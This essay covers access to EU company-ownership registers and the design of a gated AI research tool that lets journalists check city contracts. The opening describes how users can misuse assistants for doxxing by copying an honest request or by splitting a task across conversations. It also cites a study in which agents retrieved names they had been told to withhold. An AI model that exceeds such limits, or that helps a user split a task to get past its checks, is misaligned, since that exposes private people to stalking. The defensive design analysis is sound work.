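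People would disagree about some of the labels. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people about looking into someone's public information, and the answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Labelers might disagree in the same way about the road contractor's business address. Editors, privacy lawyers and doxxing victims could label the pairs independently, and the researchers could report contested pairs separately instead of settling them by majority vote.

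Two further versions would show what no assistant can do. In one, the person who wants to visit the contractor at night types the honest reporter's request word for word. The assistant receives the same text from both people, so it can't treat them differently except by chance. It can only control how much harm its standard answer would do if someone meant to misuse it.

In the other version, the user divides the job into separate requests and sends each in a new conversation, much as Chen and colleagues' agent divided its work into steps. The user asks the assistant to extract the names from a filing in one conversation and to compare two addresses in another. If the assistant doesn't recognize the names, the requests about the mayor and the groomer look alike. A company could connect a user's requests by reviewing the account's history, but that would mean monitoring reporters' research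 as well as stalkers'. Otherwise, whoever hands over the records has to establish first who the user is and what the search is for.

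## Access by purpose: European company-ownership registers and controls on research tools

European governments already check people's purpose before showing them who owns a company. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, usually through at least 25% of its shares or votes, held directly or through other companies. EU law requires every member state to keep a register of these owners. In 2018 the EU also required states to open the registers to everyone, but its highest court struck down that rule in 2022. Governments are now replacing public access with access for people who can show a suitable purpose.

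### Why investigators need the registers

A company's ordinary filings may list only a director and another company as the shareholder, so reporters checking whether a politician profits from a subsidy have to find out who ultimately owns the company. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) recounts how the anti-corruption group's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register in 2018 to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agriculture company. The branch didn't need a leak or a source inside the company.

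Luxembourg's register led to OpenLux, an investigation by the investigative reporting network Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and its partners. According to OCCRP's *Beneficial ownership data is critical in the fight against corruption*, they found companies that Italian mafia figures used to hide money and others that held real estate for the children of Russian oligarchs.

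Teige (2026), in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*, points out that anyone can still search Estonia's register by person, and may find that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner. If both had bid for the same contract, a reporter would have good reason to look further. A curious neighbour can use the same search to see every company someone owns.

### The 2022 ruling

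The court case began when a Luxembourg company and the owner of another asked the country's register to hide their details from the public, and the register refused. One of them argued that publication would reveal people's wealth and addresses and could lead to kidnapping.

In its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that public access lets a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances, then keep and spread the information. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify even a serious intrusion, and that public access helped fight it. But an earlier EU law had limited access to people with a legitimate interest, and the court found that opening the registers to everyone had not brought enough extra benefit to justify the extra intrusion. The European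 Commission objected that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court replied that this difficulty did not justify public access.

Access Info (2022), which campaigns for the right to information, criticised the judgment but noted that the court recognised a legitimate interest for the press and for civil society groups that fight money laundering. The court also held that the EU's principle of transparency concerns public bodies and can't by itself justify publishing data about private owners. When a city pays a company, the owner may be a private person, but the owner's identity can show whether officials spent public money properly. That gives reporters a much stronger claim to the owner's name than if the company only held a family's holiday home.

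Transparency International EU considers the kidnapping argument overstated, because the registers don't list anyone's net worth and owners can usually give a work address. The point about addresses is convincing, but the one about wealth is weaker, since anyone who can find the company's accounts can use them and the size of an owner's stake to estimate what the stake is worth.

In September 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to shareholders in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026). Latvia had published the names, identification numbers, contact details and holdings of every shareholder in its public limited companies, and 17 minority shareholders complained. The court held that EU data protection law doesn't allow unconditional online access to such data. It also objected that unidentified users could download the records in bulk. Publishing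 data on people with only a few shares did little for accountability, because they have no control over the company.

### Who gets in under the 2024 directive

The European Union's money-laundering directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1640, Article 12* (2024), now defines legitimate interest. The definition covers people "acting for the purpose of journalism" and civil society organisations, including academics, if their work is connected with combating money laundering, terrorist financing or the crimes that produce the laundered money, such as corruption. A reporter who wants to know who owns a badly maintained block of flats would have to connect the question to financial crime.

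Approved users may see an owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality and stake in the company. These details don't include home addresses. Journalists and civil society groups may also see past owners. Under the European Union's *Exceptions to the access rules to beneficial ownership registers* (2024), a state must hide details in exceptional cases where access would put an owner at disproportionate risk of violence or harassment, or where the owner is a child. The state must assess each case individually and publish how many exemptions it grants.

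The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1640, Article 13* (2024) sets out the vetting procedure. A register considers an applicant's function or occupation. Most applicants must also show a connection with the particular company, but journalists and civil society groups don't have to. Since 10 November 2026, registers should answer within 12 working days, though they can take longer when many people apply. Successful applicants receive a three-year certificate, which other member states must accept as proof of occupation. The register checks the user's identity at every visit and can revoke access if it reasonably suspects someone is using the data for another purpose.

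Under these rules, nobody checks the purpose of each search, so a certified reporter could look up a former partner's companies without giving a reason. But the reporter would leave a record under a real name and could lose access to the register, whereas a stranger who lies to a chatbot usually risks little. The search also wouldn't reveal where the former partner lives.

The records of who searched create a risk for journalists too. Owners can ask who has looked them up, and if it was a journalist or campaigner, the register must tell them the person's occupation but not their identity. In a town with one newspaper, the word "journalist" may be enough to identify the person. *Striking a balance* (Kiepe, 2023), written for Open Ownership, which helps governments build these registers, argues that owners should never learn who accessed their information.

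### Delays and refusals

Many investigators have had trouble getting access to company-ownership registers. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes a test of access in 14 countries in 2025, before most of the directive's detailed rules applied. Sweden granted access immediately, while France and Austria took about 20 days. Germany still hadn't answered a request from March. Spain's electronic login didn't work, and Lithuania required answers to more than 20 questions about the group's legitimate interest.

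Ireland refused the request the day it arrived, because the group hadn't linked the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Hungary took four months to refuse and asked for proof of close ties to the company, such as business or family links. Both rules work badly for investigators, because reporters often consult a register to find out whether a crime took place, and a reporter with family ties to the company would have a conflict of interest.

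The directive should remove many of these obstacles, but most governments were late in adopting it. On 25 September 2026 the Commission began proceedings against 18 member states over the access rules. In *Two months on*, Abbott Pugh (2026) checked what each had done by 25 November. Only Austria had put a new law into effect and begun granting access under it. Greece had passed a law but not opened its access route. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. Eleven countries had taken no new step. Some of the 18, including France and Luxembourg, already gave journalists some access.

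Journalists in Malta regained access in April 2026 and don't need permission for each search. Malta had shut out journalists and civil society after the 2022 ruling, according to the Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *Transparency win* (2026). Czechia, by contrast, closed its public register in December 2025 until it could introduce the new procedures, according to Kyckr, a company that sells access to register data. Repeating the 2018 discovery about the Czech prime minister might therefore be harder in Czechia than it was in Slovakia.

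Privacy-minded critics think the new rules give too many people access. OCCRP's *The EU Ruling on Ownership Transparency and What It Means for Journalists* identifies Mishcon de Reya as the law firm behind the court challenge. In a letter to the EU, Mishcon de Reya (2024) cited a reporter whom Poland had detained and then released in a prisoner swap. Several journalists' organisations had demanded his release. The firm acknowledged that he was entitled to the presumption of innocence, but argued that his case showed the danger of giving the press general access to data on millions of business owners.

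One unproven case is little evidence about journalists in general, but it does show that a press card is weak evidence of what someone will do with a search. A three-year certificate also gives a dishonest holder plenty of time to misuse it. Identity checks and revocation help only if the register's operators notice the misuse.

### A city contract, step by step

An AI research tool could adopt the registers' data limits and identity checks, and also check each search. Suppose a reporter wants to know whether any city councillor profits from the city's contracts. The city paid 400 companies last year, including a cleaning company that received €640,000 for work in schools.

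A language model would plan the search and compare records, while a separate program, the gateway, would hold the passwords to a few approved databases. The model could query the gateway for a company's owners but couldn't browse the web, and the gateway would return only permitted fields. *AgentDoxx* found that agents told to withhold a name had often retrieved it anyway, so the limits have to apply before the model receives the data.

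| Step | Fetch | Keep | Show the reporter | Allow in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The city's spending and contract records | Amounts, dates and contract numbers | Everything kept | Everything kept |
| Supplier | Company filings | Company number and directors | The company, with directors labelled as such | The company |
| Owner | The ownership register | Name, month of birth and stake | "Owner 1, 60%", with the name hidden | The stake, without a name |
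| Link to the city | Councillors' declarations of interests and the record of who approved the contract | Evidence for and against a match | The name and the evidence, if there is a possible match | The name, once an editor approves it |

The first two steps are about institutions. The tool adds up what the cleaning company received, checks whether the city invited other bids and finds the company's registration number. A reporter may already have a story at this point, for example if the city awarded the contract without a legally required competition.

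The third step needs the reporter's own certificate, because the register has to verify who is using it. Articles 12 and 13 of the directive don't mention automated agents, so a newsroom would need to ask whether its software may log in. If not, the reporter can download each record and give it to the tool. Checking all 400 suppliers would cost €2,000 at €5 a company, the fee Luxembourg and Malta charged in Transparency International's test.

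At the fourth step, the model compares owners with councillors. If the 400 companies have 600 owners and five of them might be councillors, the tool shows the reporter those five names and hides the other 595. Hiding those names could prevent a reporter who knows the city from recognising an owner as the mayor's old business partner. The reporter should therefore be able to reveal any owner's name by entering a reason, which the tool records.

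Every search starts from a company that the city has paid. Kiepe suggests a similar restriction for public registers, which would allow searches by company name but not by a person's name. The tool could still detect that two bidders share an owner by looking up both companies and comparing the results. It couldn't list everything else a particular person owns. Such a list would help some investigations, but it would also help someone who is obsessed with that person.

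Each person also has a role label, such as councillor, director, owner or bystander, which determines the fields the gateway returns. For a councillor, it returns the declaration of interests. It returns nothing for a bystander, and it does not return home addresses, medical information or family records for any role. The labels should apply to one investigation only. Otherwise, someone the tool once marked as a possible match could remain under suspicion in every later search.

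Before the newspaper names anyone, a reporter reads the original records and contacts the person, and an editor approves the name. The newspaper should keep its own search log and delete it after a fixed period. If the AI company held the log, it would see what reporters were investigating, and someone could subpoena the log.

### Where the design runs into trouble

A sole trader has no entry in an ownership register, because the person and the business are legally the same. The city's payment records may already give the trader's name and home address. Someone who earned €3,000 for teaching piano in schools has a much stronger claim to privacy than a consultant who received €300,000. The tool could hide the names of sole traders below a yearly total of, say, €10,000. It should add up all of a trader's contracts first, or an official could hide €90,000 by splitting it into ten contracts of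 €9,000. Small-cell suppression, which hides figures based on only a few records, wouldn't work because it would also hide the consultant if all the money came from one contract.

The ban on family data causes more difficulty. Suppose the council leader's sister owns the cleaning company. The tool can access her name and stake, but no record connecting her to the leader unless the leader has declared the relationship. A reporter who receives a tip could enter the claimed relationship and the evidence for it. Once an editor approved the check, the gateway would check that one claim and return "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown". The sister would then count as the owner of a supplier, so the reporter could examine her contract with the city but not her children or her health.

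The tool will still miss relatives whom nobody has suspected. Assembling family trees for all 600 owners could find more of them, but it would expose hundreds of families to find perhaps one conflict of interest. The city is better placed to find these relatives. It can require officials to declare their relatives' businesses, and the directive gives public authorities access to information on the owners of companies that bid for contracts. Open Ownership's *Effective access to beneficial ownership information* notes that a resolution under the UN's anti-corruption convention also calls for procurement agencies to have access. Reporters can then scrutinize the city, rather than the families, by asking whether it made the check.

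The tool can also accuse the wrong person when two people share a name. Checking the month and year of birth helps, but less so for common names. Suppose 299 other people share a councillor's name and their births are spread evenly over 50 years, or 600 months. The chance that at least one of them was born in the same month and year as the councillor is 1 − (599/600)²⁹⁹, or about 39%. If only 12 other people share the name, it falls to 2%. The tool should therefore report how common a name is and mark the match as unresolved until something else confirms it, such as a signature on a company filing or the councillor's own answer. If the newsroom still identifies the wrong person, it can use the log to find who received the name and needs a correction.

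None of these controls can prevent a user from copying a name into an unrestricted search agent. Blocking exports wouldn't help much, since anyone can retype a name from a screen. Hiding the other 595 owners limits how many people a user can expose this way, and the log may help show where a leaked name came from. A newspaper could then remove the user's access. European Union rules similarly provide for registers to notify each other when they revoke someone's certificate. The risk of losing access deters a reporter with a career to protect, but hardly deters someone who already knows the name and doesn't need the tool.

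### Tiers on investigative platforms

Some investigative platforms already give some users more access than others. Aleph, OCCRP's search platform for company records, leaks and other documents, has long offered some collections to the public and reserved others for journalists OCCRP has approved. Teams can also upload files that only they can see.

These tiers control who can open a collection, but they do much less to control what an approved reporter looks for inside it. A reporter who can search for a minister's name can also search for a neighbour's. Reporters often need that freedom because they don't know at the start of an investigation which names will matter. The city-contract tool would be too narrow for most work on leaked files, but it suits routine monitoring, in which the newspaper asks the same question about hundreds of companies and most of the people it checks have done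 nothing wrong.

The two approaches can work together. A newspaper could run the narrow tool on every city contract and let a small team investigate the few suspicious ones in Aleph. The narrow tool's results would give the team a reason to look up each person, and fewer people at the newspaper would have access to everything.

### Who decides who is a journalist

Any system that vets its users gives whoever does the vetting power over reporters. Kiepe warns that letting governments decide who may see ownership data would undermine the data's use for holding those governments to account, especially where people distrust the government and civil society is under pressure. The worry is more than theoretical, since Transparency International was refused access in Ireland and Hungary despite being one of the best-known anti-corruption groups in the world. A small local group would have had less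 chance of getting access and less money to appeal. Officials may also misunderstand who needs access. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* describes an applicant who was told to provide a journalist's ID despite not working in the media.

Under the directive, the officials who run the registers can refuse access only on listed grounds, must explain a refusal, and can't prevent the applicant from appealing. The rule that states must recognise each other's certificates may help most. If Austria certifies a reporter, Hungary has to accept that as proof of the reporter's occupation. But Hungary could still refuse access by claiming to suspect that the reporter would misuse the data, and an appeal might take longer than the reporter's investigation.

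An AI company that vetted journalists would have fewer restraints. Unless a law or contract required it, the company wouldn't have to give reasons or offer an appeal. It would also have a conflict of interest. The Midas Project, for example, might need OpenAI's permission to use the company's best research tool to investigate it. Press associations or universities could do the vetting instead. If the company accepted certificates from any of several of them, no single one could shut a reporter out, but dishonest applicants would go to the least careful one.

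Vetting would also matter less if fewer steps required it. In the city-contract search, anyone should be able to use the payment and supplier steps without applying, because they reveal little about private people, apart from sole traders, whose details the gateway can hide. Only the owner and matching steps need a certificate. Someone who failed the vetting could still show that the city paid €640,000 without inviting other bids, and could take that finding to a newspaper or an auditor with access to the other steps.

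Whether bloggers get access depends largely on how registers interpret the directive. "Acting for the purpose of journalism" describes an activity, so a nurse who writes about the city council in the evenings could qualify. But registers also have to consider an applicant's "function or occupation", and an official might reject the nurse on that basis. Accepting published articles as proof would solve the problem for people who have already written some, but not for a resident who has never published anything and has just noticed something odd in the city's accounts.
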